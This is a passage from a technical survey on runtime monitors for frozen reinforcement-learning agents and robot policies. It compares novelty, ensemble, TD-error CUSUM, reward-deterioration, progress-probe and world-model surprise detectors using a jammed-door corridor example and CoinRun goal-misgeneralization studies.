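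Römer and colleagues also found that neither novelty nor uncertainty alone reliably indicates failure. Some policies cope with new situations, and a policy may be briefly uncertain during a successful run. Their system therefore raises an alarm only if both the novelty score and the entropy of the planned actions are high over a short period. Across five simulated and real robot environments, it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the methods they compared it with. But it misses a failure if either signal looks normal, and both can look normal at a jammed door.

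No detector can respond to a moved goal until the change is in the agent's view. After that, it may be the easiest kind of change to detect. If the goal was always on the same tile in training, the first image with the goal elsewhere is new, and a detector that reads raw observations can respond at once. If training varied the goal's position, the image is familiar, but the agent's policy probably handles it correctly.

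| Score | Observation is identical | Network ignores the changed feature | Change is out of view at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or distillation on raw observations | No response to a single observation | Can respond | Can respond once the change is visible |
| Distance or distillation on the policy's features | No response to a single observation | No response | Can respond later if the features change |
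| Policy entropy | No response unless the policy has memory | No response | Can respond later if the policy uses the changed feature |
| Disagreement among value functions | No response unless the networks have memory | Can respond only if some networks use the feature | Can respond later if the networks lack data on the new view |

The ensemble's entry in the third column depends on luck. If the coin's position never varies, all the networks can learn to ignore the coin, and they will then agree on the same wrong value. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents whose training differed only in the random seed could prefer different features, so an ensemble may include networks that disagree, but an engineer can't count on this.

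### What disagreement among value functions measures

Networks in an ensemble agree where they have plenty of data because training pushes them all towards the same answer. Where data is scarce, their different starting weights and samples lead to different predictions. Mittag and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty from missing knowledge, not as a complete measure of abnormality.

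Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't detect stale values. Suppose an agent has opened a door 1,000 times without a failure, starting with a uniform prior over the door's reliability. If that reliability never changes, Bayes' rule puts the probability of success at about 0.999, with a standard deviation of about 0.001, however old the data is. Now suppose that a working door has a 1% chance of jamming each day and nobody repairs it. After 30 days without a visit, the probability that it is jammed is about 26%. The ensemble's disagreement corresponds to the standard deviation of 0.001, and nothing in its training represents the 26% chance of a jam.

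After the jam, the frozen value functions disagree at d by the same amount however often the agent bumps into the door. Letting them learn may not help either. If each bump lowers every estimate in the ensemble by 1%, as in the earlier example, their disagreement also shrinks by 1% per bump, even though all the values are still far too high.

Disagreement can be useful when the problem really is a lack of data. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) examined agents that learned in a limited number of levels and then faced new ones without further training. In a gridworld with lava, averaging the $Q$ values of nine DQN agents reduced the number of deaths in new layouts. The researchers then trained five PPO agents in CoinRun, where averaging did not significantly reduce deaths, and tested whether the agents' value functions could at least predict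 them. They combined the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five values into a single score,

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each part. If the score crossed a threshold, a human would in principle take over. They calculated ROC curves from one run in each of 1,000 new levels, for agents trained on 10 or 200 levels, and asked whether a death would follow within 1 or 10 steps.

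OATML, the Oxford machine learning group that did the work, reports that including the standard deviation clearly improved predictions for agents trained on 10 levels with a window of one step. It helped less with a window of ten steps or with 200 training levels. The smaller benefit with 200 levels is expected if disagreement measures missing data, since agents trained on more levels have fewer gaps in their experience.

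The practical value of these predictions is doubtful. A jump in CoinRun can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent can't change course in mid-air, so a warning one step ahead would often come too late for a person to intervene. The new levels also came from the same distribution as the training levels, and lava was deadly in all of them. The study tested whether agents could recognise gaps in their experience, so its results don't show that an ensemble can detect a change in the rules.

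### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several of these scores on a visible change that the agent ignored. They trained one PPO agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on the random-coin levels with 1,000 seeds. At each step, a score determined whether the agent acted alone or asked the expert to choose that action. Asking carried no penalty, but the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking.

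Five of the scores used the agent's output: the highest action probability, the highest *logit* (the network's raw output before it is converted to a probability), the probability and logit of the action the agent chose, and the entropy. The thresholds came from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability was in the lowest 20% of those recorded in training.

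The agent collected more coins with each of the five scores than when acting alone, and no score was significantly better than the others. But the request rates suggest that the scores barely responded to the change. A threshold that 20% of training steps would have crossed was also crossed on almost exactly 20% of test steps, and the same was true of other percentages, so the agent was about as confident overall as it had been in training.

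The requests also came late. The agent rarely asked for help near the coin in the middle of a level, and it asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent was responding to the missing coin and the level not ending. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it had little experience beyond that point.

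The researchers next tried Deep SVDD on the raw images and, separately, on the features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. The raw-image version did only slightly better than the scores based on actions, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. The feature version did clearly better, which seems to contradict the argument that such features hide the change. However, its requests were spread over the whole level and were unrelated to whether the coin was in view.

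A rule that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as the Deep SVDD methods and significantly better than the five scores based on actions. Random requests often come early in a level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. Deep SVDD with internal features may have done well only because it also asked early, so its better results are not evidence that it detected anything.

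### Did the agent represent the coin at all?

To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the random-coin levels. At every step, each controller chose between the agent's action and the expert's. One controller received the raw image and the other the agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and they also outperformed the expert alone. A real operator couldn't use this approach, because it requires training in the changed environment.

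| Controller's input | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The controller that received the raw image learned to ask for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The one that received the agent's internal features tended to ask for help near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a controller that couldn't locate the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

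The evidence supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. Asking near ledges worked so well that the second controller would have gained little from using faint information about the coin, even if the features contained some. Training a small classifier to find the coin from the features alone would test this more directly. The result does agree with the finding by Langosco and colleagues that a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates.

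*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison by an overlapping team, found similar results. It tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand over to an expert in 19 environments, including CoinRun and a version of DoorKey whose test mazes differed in size from the training mazes. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities or logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. Among controllers trained with access to the test environment, those whose inputs included the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 than those that used only the agent's features or action probabilities. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to do its task alone doesn't acquire useful, easily accessible information about its own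 uncertainty.

### A rule that ignores the observation

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues returned to CoinRun in a follow-up paper, *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert* (2026). Plaut summarises its results in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* and lists it as under submission. In this version, once the agent asks for help, the expert plays the rest of the level. The methods compared included an ensemble, Deep SVDD on images and on internal features, and a baseline that decides at random at the start of each level whether to ask for help.

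Neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat this baseline. The two best methods were the score based on the highest action probability and a heuristic that asks for help with a fixed probability at every step. The score may have done well because of the new form of help, in which the expert keeps control. An agent that asks only at the right wall has already passed the coin, but the expert can go back for it.

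The heuristic is the same rule as the random one in the 2024 study. It works as a measure of time spent, because the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked. With a probability $q$ per step, the chance of at least one request in $t$ steps is

$$1 - (1-q)^t$$

In the corridor with the jammed door, a normal run always takes 5 steps. If $q$ is 0.02, the agent asks for help in about 10% of normal runs and in 87% of runs where it is stuck for 100 steps. A plain timer would do better here, since an alarm at the sixth step would never be false. In CoinRun, levels vary in length, so a timer would have to allow for the longest normal runs.

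Plaut describes even the best results as only moderately successful and points out that the heuristic depends on the fact that going to the wall instead of the coin in CoinRun does no harm, which leaves time to ask for help afterwards. If reaching the wrong goal killed the agent or damaged something, a measure of time spent would often raise the alarm too late. It would also fail to detect a newly opened shortcut, because an agent that keeps taking its old route still finishes on time.

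## Can rewards and the value function itself raise the alarm?

A jammed door can look exactly like a working one, so a score based on a single observation cannot detect the jam. But a value function predicts future rewards, so an operator can check its predictions against what happens, without changing the agent's weights. The check can cover a single step (the TD error), a whole episode (predicted against actual return) or the agent's progress towards its goal.

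The operator of a PPO agent has to keep the critic, which otherwise has no use after training. Most of the checks also need the reward, which is easy to obtain in a simulator but often hard to obtain elsewhere. In a task like DoorKey, though, every reward before the goal is 0, so a monitor can fill in 0 until the agent reaches the goal.

### Adding up small errors

Each bump into the jammed door produces a TD error of −0.081. A single error of that size could be an ordinary inaccuracy of the network, but a long series of them probably isn't. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which Page published in 1954, adds up such evidence step by step.

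Let $x_t = -\delta_t$, so that a step that turns out worse than predicted counts as positive. Suppose these numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that their mean is 0 in the old environment and $m$ after a change. The evidence for a change from one step is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable $x_t$ is under each assumption:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{changed}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{unchanged}}(x_t)} = \frac{m}{\sigma^2}\left(x_t - \frac{m}{2}\right)$$

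If the change came at step $j$, the total evidence is the sum of these terms from $j$ until now. Nobody knows $j$, so the test uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or 0 if every sum is negative. The factor $m/\sigma^2$ is constant and can be dropped. Writing $k$ for $m/2$, the largest sum then follows a simple rule:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The *allowance* $k$ is the amount of error per step that the test tolerates. The best allowance for detecting a shift of 0.081 is half of that, or about 0.04.

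Suppose the threshold is 0.4. While the agent walks from J to d, the TD errors are 0 and the score stays at 0. Each bump then adds $0.081 - 0.04 = 0.041$. The score is 0.369 after nine bumps and 0.410 after ten, so the alarm comes at the tenth bump. If the door came unstuck before that, the errors would return to 0 and the score would fall by 0.04 per step until it reached 0 again.

A plain timer would still be faster in this corridor. CUSUM is more useful where normal runs vary in length, because its score starts to rise at the first bump.

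### How noise and bias loosen the settings

A real critic makes errors at every step, so an operator has to set both numbers high enough to avoid frequent false alarms. With a perfect critic, both could be close to zero, and the alarm would go off at the first bump. The table keeps the allowance at 0.04 and uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors.

| Standard deviation of normal TD errors | Average steps between false alarms, with a threshold of 0.4 | Threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 steps | Bumps before the alarm at that threshold |
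|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 million | 0.31 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 1.18 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4.26 | 104 |

The monitor is very reliable when the noise is 0.05, but at 0.1 it raises a false alarm every 36 runs. Raising the threshold fixes this, but the agent then bumps into the door 29 times before the alarm goes off.

The discount factor also matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each bump has an error of only −0.0098, which is below the allowance, so the score never rises. An allowance of 0.0049 would suit this smaller shift, but even without noise the alarm would take 82 bumps to go off.

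A critic that consistently overestimates can cause false alarms. Suppose it values every square in the corridor 0.3 too high. In a normal run, the first four errors are −0.03, which the allowance absorbs. The last is −0.3, because the agent expected 1.3 and received 1, and it raises the score to 0.26. If the monitor doesn't reset the score between runs, it reaches 0.48 at the end of the second run and triggers a false alarm. Bias in the other direction can hide a real change. If the critic valued d at 0.4 instead of 0.81, each bump would have an error of −0.04, exactly the allowance, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

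An operator can reduce these problems by recording the average error at each point of normal runs and subtracting it. This requires many runs from before the change, and it assumes that errors at different steps are largely independent. They usually aren't, because a network that overestimates the value of one square tends to overestimate its neighbours too.

### Why a small TD error does not prove an accurate value

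*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) examined how well the Bellman error, which is the TD error averaged over everything that could happen next, reflects the true error of a value function. The two can differ greatly. If every value is too high by 1, most of the error cancels between the present state and the next, leaving a Bellman error of only $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 for a discount factor of 0.99. If each value is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the expected size of the Bellman error is 1, a hundred times larger, even though the values are equally far from the truth.

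Conversely, with the same discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100, an equally wide range.

Missing data makes the Bellman error an even less reliable sign of wrong values. In a small example by Fujimoto and colleagues, no state gives a reward, so every true value is 0. The data contain one transition, from state $s_0$ to state $s_1$. If the network assigns $C$ to $s_0$ and $C/\gamma$ to $s_1$, the Bellman error on that transition is 0, however large $C$ is. Similarly, the agent's first two moves in the corridor have TD errors of 0.

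This also happened with real networks. Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions on a million transitions collected by the policy they were evaluating. The method that directly minimised the Bellman error reached the lowest Bellman error, but its values were less accurate than those of a method that did not minimise it directly. Although the study concerns training, its result also applies to monitoring. A low TD error does not show that the values are right, so an operator should compare TD errors with their own earlier level.

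### Predicted and actual return

The most direct way to check a value is to wait and compare it with the reward that arrives. At J the critic predicts 0.6561, but a run that ends at the jammed door returns 0. This gap is eight times the error from one bump, and cancellation between neighbouring values cannot hide it.

The discounted TD errors so far add up to the part of the gap that is already visible, so there is no need to wait for the end. After ten bumps, the agent has received no reward and is still at d, twelve steps after the start. The rewards so far plus the discounted value of its current position come to $0.9^{12} \times 0.81 \approx 0.229$, which is 0.427 less than predicted.

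Discounting makes this check insensitive to problems late in a long episode. If d were 50 steps from the start, the prediction at the start would be only about 0.004, and losing all of it would be hard to notice. A monitor for long tasks should therefore restart the comparison at later states.

A single return is also a noisy measurement. An agent that normally succeeds in 80% of episodes fails one in five even when nothing has changed, so one failure is weak evidence of a problem. Three failures in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, if the episodes are independent. Detecting a change reliably therefore takes several failed episodes.

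### Testing for falling rewards

An operator can also monitor rewards alone. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) designed a test for a fixed agent whose environment may get worse. They point out that CUSUM and similar tests usually assume independent samples, but in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast, rewards stayed correlated over hundreds of steps. The variance of the rewards also changed during an episode.

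Their solution is to treat all the rewards of an episode as one long vector $X$. From recorded normal episodes they estimate its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and they then compute a weighted sum:

$$s(X) = \mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1} X$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If $s$ falls below a threshold, the test reports a deterioration. The weights favour steps at which the reward is normally steady. Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a change lowers both by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the drop is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum gives the noisy reward a hundredth of the weight, and the same change lowers it by a full standard deviation. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no other test is better if the rewards are normally distributed and all fall by the same amount.

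To set the threshold, they simulate thousands of sequences of 30 or 50 episodes by drawing whole episodes at random from the recordings, which preserves the correlations within each episode. They run the test on every sequence and choose the threshold at which 5% of the sequences cause a false alarm. On fresh episodes from the unchanged environment, the false alarm rate was close to 5%.

The experiments used A2C agents in HalfCheetah, Pendulum (balancing a pole) and Humanoid (walking). When Greenberg and Mannor increased the penalty on the agent's movements, their tests detected the change in every case, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average of the rewards failed to detect even a tripled penalty in Pendulum. The recordings contained between 3,000 and 10,000 episodes, though 300 were enough for reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

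The weighted sum failed to detect a longer pole in Pendulum because the steady rewards, which carry most of the weight, rose slightly while most others fell. Greenberg and Mannor recommend running several tests side by side, including the plain average, and this combination did reasonably well in every scenario.

All three tasks give informative rewards throughout the episode. In DoorKey the rewards are 0 until the goal, so the test has no information until normal episodes start to finish, and from then on it works much like a timer.

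### Comparing recent behaviour with earlier behaviour

Other methods don't assume that rewards fall in any particular way. In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to tell the rewards of the last 500 steps from those of the 500 steps before. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, which scores 0. Perfect separation scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a change. In the corridor, 50 steps of normal running contain ten rewards and 50 steps at the jammed door contain none, so the two are easy to separate. But most of the last 500 steps have to come from after the jam, so the agent would bump into the door hundreds of times before the change was detected.

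After a detection, the method estimates the damage to each action value as the difference between the value functions for the new and old environments:

$$\text{DoE}(s,a) = Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

This "discrepancy of environment" directly measures how stale a value is. For route A at J, it would be −0.6561 if the agent keeps following its old policy. But computing it requires $Q_{\text{new}}$, which a frozen agent doesn't learn. Duan and colleagues built the method for agents that continue to train, and use the measure to decide which old experiences are still worth learning from. In HalfCheetah, after a drastic change in friction and joint damping, their agent earned 9,856 on average, against 8,044 for the best alternative. They don't report detection delays or false alarm rates, so the results support using the method to help agents relearn but don't show how well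 it would work as an alarm.

They don't rely on TD errors because in a learning agent these errors rise both when the environment changes and when the policy does. Freezing the policy removes this ambiguity. Reward sequences are often noisy, which makes detectors less stable and delays the alarm, according to *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

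*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) presents a method that needs no rewards. It writes each episode as a string of visited states and compares strings by their *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A normal run in the corridor reads J, c, d, door, e, goal. The first six entries of a run with a jammed door read J, c, d, d, d, d, which is a distance of 3 from the normal run. A statistical test then checks whether the distances in recent episodes differ from those in earlier ones.

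Lee and Shim compared ten distance and similarity measures for detecting random changes they made to the transition probabilities of a 5×5 maze, where moves went astray 20% of the time. None gave a false alarm, and each detected between 62.5% and 100% of the real changes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, each detected between 57% and 100%, and one gave a false alarm.

These figures are less convincing than they look. Lee and Shim tested each measure on only eight real changes and ten unchanged cases in the maze. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would give no false alarms in ten independent unchanged cases about 60% of the time. In CartPole, they trained a new DQN agent for every setting of gravity or pole length, so the distances may reflect differences between agents as well as between environments. The maze episodes also ran until the agent reached the goal, so an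 episode with the agent stuck at a jammed door would never end. A jammed door changes only one part of the environment, and Lee and Shim leave such changes to future work.

### Does the reward come too late?

A serious weakness of any monitor that depends on reward is that it may raise the alarm too late. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) tracks errors in predicted observations as well as in predicted rewards, because reward alone may give only a sparse or delayed signal. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, the monitor can't detect a missing reward until the agent should have arrived. An alarm after several bad episodes is of very little use when a mistake can break a machine or injure someone.

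The value function partly addresses this because it estimates future reward from the current state, so a TD error can reveal a problem long before any reward is due, as it does at the jammed door. The same paper gives a reason to keep such a signal even where observations are easier to check: an unexpected observation doesn't show whether the change affects the task.

But this answer works better for sparse reward than for harmful mistakes. If someone replaces the floor of the doorway with lava and the network doesn't recognise it, the agent steps in and the episode ends. The TD error is −0.81, large enough to trigger an alarm immediately, but the agent is already in the lava. A TD error compares a prediction with something that has happened, so it can help limit repeated damage but cannot prevent the first instance.

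The signal also depends on the quality of the critic. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the wall at the end of the level, and its estimates did not respond significantly to the coin. If the agent ran past a coin in the middle of a level, the predicted value would have kept rising as usual. A large error would appear only at the wall, when the agent did not receive the expected 10 points.

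### Robots that act consistently and get nowhere

Many robot policies learn by imitating people and have no value function, so their monitors need another measure of whether the task is going well. The obvious one is progress, which is closely related to value. In the corridor, where the only reward is at the end, a value $V$ implies that the goal is $1 + \ln V / \ln \gamma$ steps away. At d this gives three steps. A monitor can detect the problem if the estimate is still three steps after ten bumps.

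Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024 and described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines two detectors. The robots it watches plan several actions ahead, carry out a few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. The first detector measures how much these plans differ where they overlap. It can miss a robot that keeps pushing against a jammed door, because the robot's plan stays the same. Alone, it caught only 44% of failures in which robots acted consistently but made no progress. The second detector gives a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, a video of the attempt, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. Together, the detectors caught 93% of these failures, but the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

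On a real robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Twenty runs are too few to estimate its error rates precisely. The video model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to knock something over.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, obtain a progress estimate from the policy itself. They take the internal activations of a robot policy called π0.5 during successful runs and fit a linear formula that predicts the fraction of the run still to come. In use, the monitor compares this prediction $\hat\zeta$ with the fraction that should remain after $t$ steps if a successful run takes $\mu$ steps on average:

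$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If such a probe worked perfectly in the corridor, it would predict at d that 0.6 of the run remains. That is correct when the agent first arrives, but every bump puts the agent another 0.2 behind schedule. A slow but successful run would also fall behind, so the threshold has to allow for normal variation.

In 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the probe distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.909. It needed no examples of failure and ran more than 10,000 times faster than a fine-tuned video-based model with a similar score. But it was slow to raise alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

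The results on a real robot varied by task. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for scoring individual moments of each run, although the plain mean of the six task scores they list is 0.72. Stacking blocks scored 0.87. Pouring coffee beans scored 0.26, far worse than guessing, perhaps because a few spilled beans hardly affect the image or the robot's movements. Yet the same task scored 0.84 when the probe had not trained on it. With only 20 runs per task, none of these individual scores is reliable. Sentinel's consistency detector, tested here without its video model, was close to guessing in both simulation (0.48) and the real world (0.45), which suggests that most of these failures were not erratic.

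A monitor can do better if it is trained on examples of failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break the activations of a robot policy into features with names such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". Their monitor, MIND, records how long each feature stays active and how often it switches on and off, and learns which patterns precede failure. Its AUROC was 0.991 for the π0.5 policy. MIND can also report which features contributed to an alarm, for example that "gripper closing next" became active although "gripper near the bowl" never did.

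MIND's training takes lack of progress into account. Ahmed and colleagues date the start of a failure partly by when a set share of successful runs had reached the stage that the failed run never reaches. But the training needs recordings of failed runs, so it can't include a jam that hasn't happened yet. The high score therefore shows how well MIND recognises failures broadly like those it was trained on, and isn't comparable with scores from monitors trained only on successes.

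Progress estimates can be wrong. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models that estimate from video how well a robot's task is going, using 2,792 recorded attempts at 35 tasks. Some models that tracked forward progress well responded poorly when the robot undid its work. In some cases, the estimate rose while the video ran backwards, or recovered after the robot tried and failed to correct a mistake. A monitor with this defect could, for example, report progress while an agent walks back and forth in front of a jammed door.

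### Changes that no passive test can find

All of these monitors are passive, meaning that they observe the agent's behavior without influencing it. The probability that the agent follows a particular path is the product of the probability of the starting state, the probability that the policy chooses each action, and the probability that each action leads to the next state on the path.

If a change affects only actions that the frozen policy never takes, every factor in this product stays the same for every path the agent can follow, and so do the rewards on those paths. Any score that a monitor computes from the paths and rewards has the same distribution before and after the change, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

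The wall panel that opened next to J is such a change. The return, the sequence of states and the rate of progress all stay normal, as do the TD errors. A blockage on route B doesn't change them either. It does no harm until the door jams and somebody counts on route B as the alternative.

An agent whose policy has some randomness might go through the open panel once. If the network correctly values the square beyond it at 0.9, the TD error is +0.154, because the agent has done better than expected. The CUSUM test counts only negative errors, so the operator would need a second test with the sign reversed. Even then, one visit adds only 0.114 to the score, well below the threshold of 0.4.

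The remedy is to test actions deliberately, as Sutton's exploration bonus made learning agents do. *DARLING* (2026) does this on a schedule. It first tries actions at random, then selects the state-action pairs it visited most often and applies change tests to each pair's record of rewards and transitions. In the corridor, an operator could make the agent try the closed panel on one run in 100. Each attempt wastes a step and lowers that run's return from 0.6561 to 0.5905, an average loss of 0.1% across all runs. If the panel opened, the agent would find out within 100 runs and could then earn 0.81 per run.

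Checking takes this little effort only because the agent knows where to look and checking a closed panel does no harm. In a building with many walls, a schedule that covers only frequently visited places would miss an opening anywhere else. Testing whether an action is still dangerous can also cause the accident that the monitor is supposed to prevent.

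## Can predicting what happens next raise the alarm?

At square d in the corridor, the jam can be detected from the result of pushing forward but not from a single image. A detector that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action will predict the view from the doorway, so it can detect the jam at the first bump. It needs only a model of how the environment behaved during training, without a reward or a value function.

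Suppose the model gives "doorway" a probability of 99.9% and "still at d" 0.1%. A common measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of what happened, which is 0.001 if the door opens and 6.9 if it doesn't. The TD error of the same bump was only −0.081, or −0.0098 with a discount factor of 0.99. Surprise doesn't depend on the discount factor or on the distance to the goal, so it doesn't shrink in long tasks.

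The surprise depends on how predictable the environment was. If the door had stuck one time in ten during training, a good model would give "still at d" a probability of 10% and a surprise of only 2.3. One bump would then mean little, but three in a row would have a probability of 0.1%.

*A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) calls a change like the jammed door a *functional novelty*, because it alters what actions do without a visual cue. A *visual novelty* alters the picture, for example by adding an object. A model that predicts pictures can respond to both kinds of novelty.

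### Predicting each sensor reading

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early detector of this kind, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). A quantile is a value below which a given share of outcomes falls. Learning quantiles gives the network a range of likely outcomes instead of a single forecast. Each feature of the observation, such as a robot's speed or a joint's angle, has its own network with a memory of earlier readings.

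The detector uses an ensemble of five such networks per feature, and each network draws eight forecasts. The score is the average distance between these 40 forecasts and the actual reading $f_t$:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} \left| f_t - \hat f_t^{(i)} \right|$$

If the corridor's squares are numbered 0 to 5, the score is 1 when all the forecasts at d are 3 (the doorway) and the agent stays at 2. A CUSUM test then adds up the scores until the total crosses a threshold. RIQN doesn't take the agent's action as input, but when the policy is frozen, the action is usually predictable from the earlier readings.

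Averaging can produce a high score in noisy environments even when nothing has changed. If a reading is 0 or 1 with equal probability, about half of the forecasts are wrong whichever value arrives, so the score is about 0.5. The transition model that Mittag and colleagues tested uses the squared distance to the closest forecast instead, which stays near zero for any outcome that was common in training.

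Danesh and Fern tested RIQN on seven control tasks, after training it on 10,000 normal runs of each. In the test runs, they either corrupted the sensors or changed the physics, for example by adding wind, altering gravity or weakening a robot's motors. They avoided changes that made the agent crash soon afterwards, because a crash is easy to detect.

Sensor faults were much easier to detect than changes in the physics. RIQN's AUROC was above 0.97 for sensor faults in six of the seven tasks, but between 0.78 and 0.87 for physics changes. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, replacing RIQN's memory with a fixed window of past readings lowered the average AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78. A single network also did worse than an ensemble of five in every task.

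The alarms were less convincing than the scores. RIQN raised a false alarm on about 10% of normal time steps, which in the corridor would mean one every two runs. It detected changes in the physics after 3 to 7 steps on average, but a detector that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would take only about ten steps on average. Danesh and Fern consider the false alarm rate far too high for practical use and think that lowering it enough will probably require a fundamentally different approach.

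### What a world model expects to see

DreamerV2 trains its policy inside a *world model*, a learned model of the environment. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses that same model to detect novelty, so the detector needs no additional network.

DreamerV2 describes each situation with a history $h_t$ and a code $z_t$. The history is a running summary that the network updates from the previous history, code and action. The code describes the current picture $x_t$ using 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. These variables are *latent*, meaning that the network learns them and nobody specifies what they stand for.

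The network calculates the probabilities of the code twice. Before it sees the picture, it predicts the code from the history alone, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. Afterwards it uses both, $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The model's surprise is the divergence between the code computed with the picture and the code computed without it. It is zero if the two codes are identical and positive otherwise. DreamerV2 is trained to make this divergence small, so it is normally low in a familiar environment.

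### A limit that moves with the picture

Most detectors compare such a number with a fixed threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare it with a limit that the same network calculates afresh at every step. Writing $h_0$ for an empty history, they raise an alarm if this inequality fails:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big] \le \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)\big]$$

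The left side is the surprise, which measures how far the picture differs from the prediction based on history. The first term on the right measures how wrong the network would be with neither a history nor a picture, and the second measures how wrong it would be with the picture alone. Their difference is how much the picture helps a network without a history. The alarm goes off when the surprise is greater than this difference.

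In a simplified example, the code has only two values, "in the doorway" and "still at d". After a push, the probability of "in the doorway" given the history is 95%. With no information, the network assigns 50% to each value. It assigns 90% to the correct value from the picture alone, and 99% from the picture and history together.

| Quantity | Door opens | Door is jammed | Picture that makes sense only with the history |
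|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.025 | 2.910 | 0.025 |
| Divergence from knowing nothing | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Divergence from the picture alone | 0.071 | 0.071 | 2.225 |
| Limit | 0.566 | 0.566 | −1.588 |
| Alarm | No | Yes | Yes |

Zollicoffer and colleagues distinguish two cases, and the last column shows the first. The network reads the picture correctly when it also has its history, but assigns 90% probability to the wrong value when it has only the picture. The picture alone is worse than no information, so the limit is negative. The surprise is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so it always exceeds the limit and sets off the alarm. In the second case the limit is zero or positive, and the alarm goes off only if the surprise exceeds it, as at the jammed door.

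The method has no threshold to tune because both sides of the inequality come from the same network on the same scale. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that setting a threshold requires some idea in advance of how large the changes will be, which is only partly true. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) sets its threshold at five standard deviations from the average reconstruction loss in the normal environment, which requires no knowledge of future changes. But someone still has to choose the number of standard deviations, and that choice determines how many changes the detector misses.

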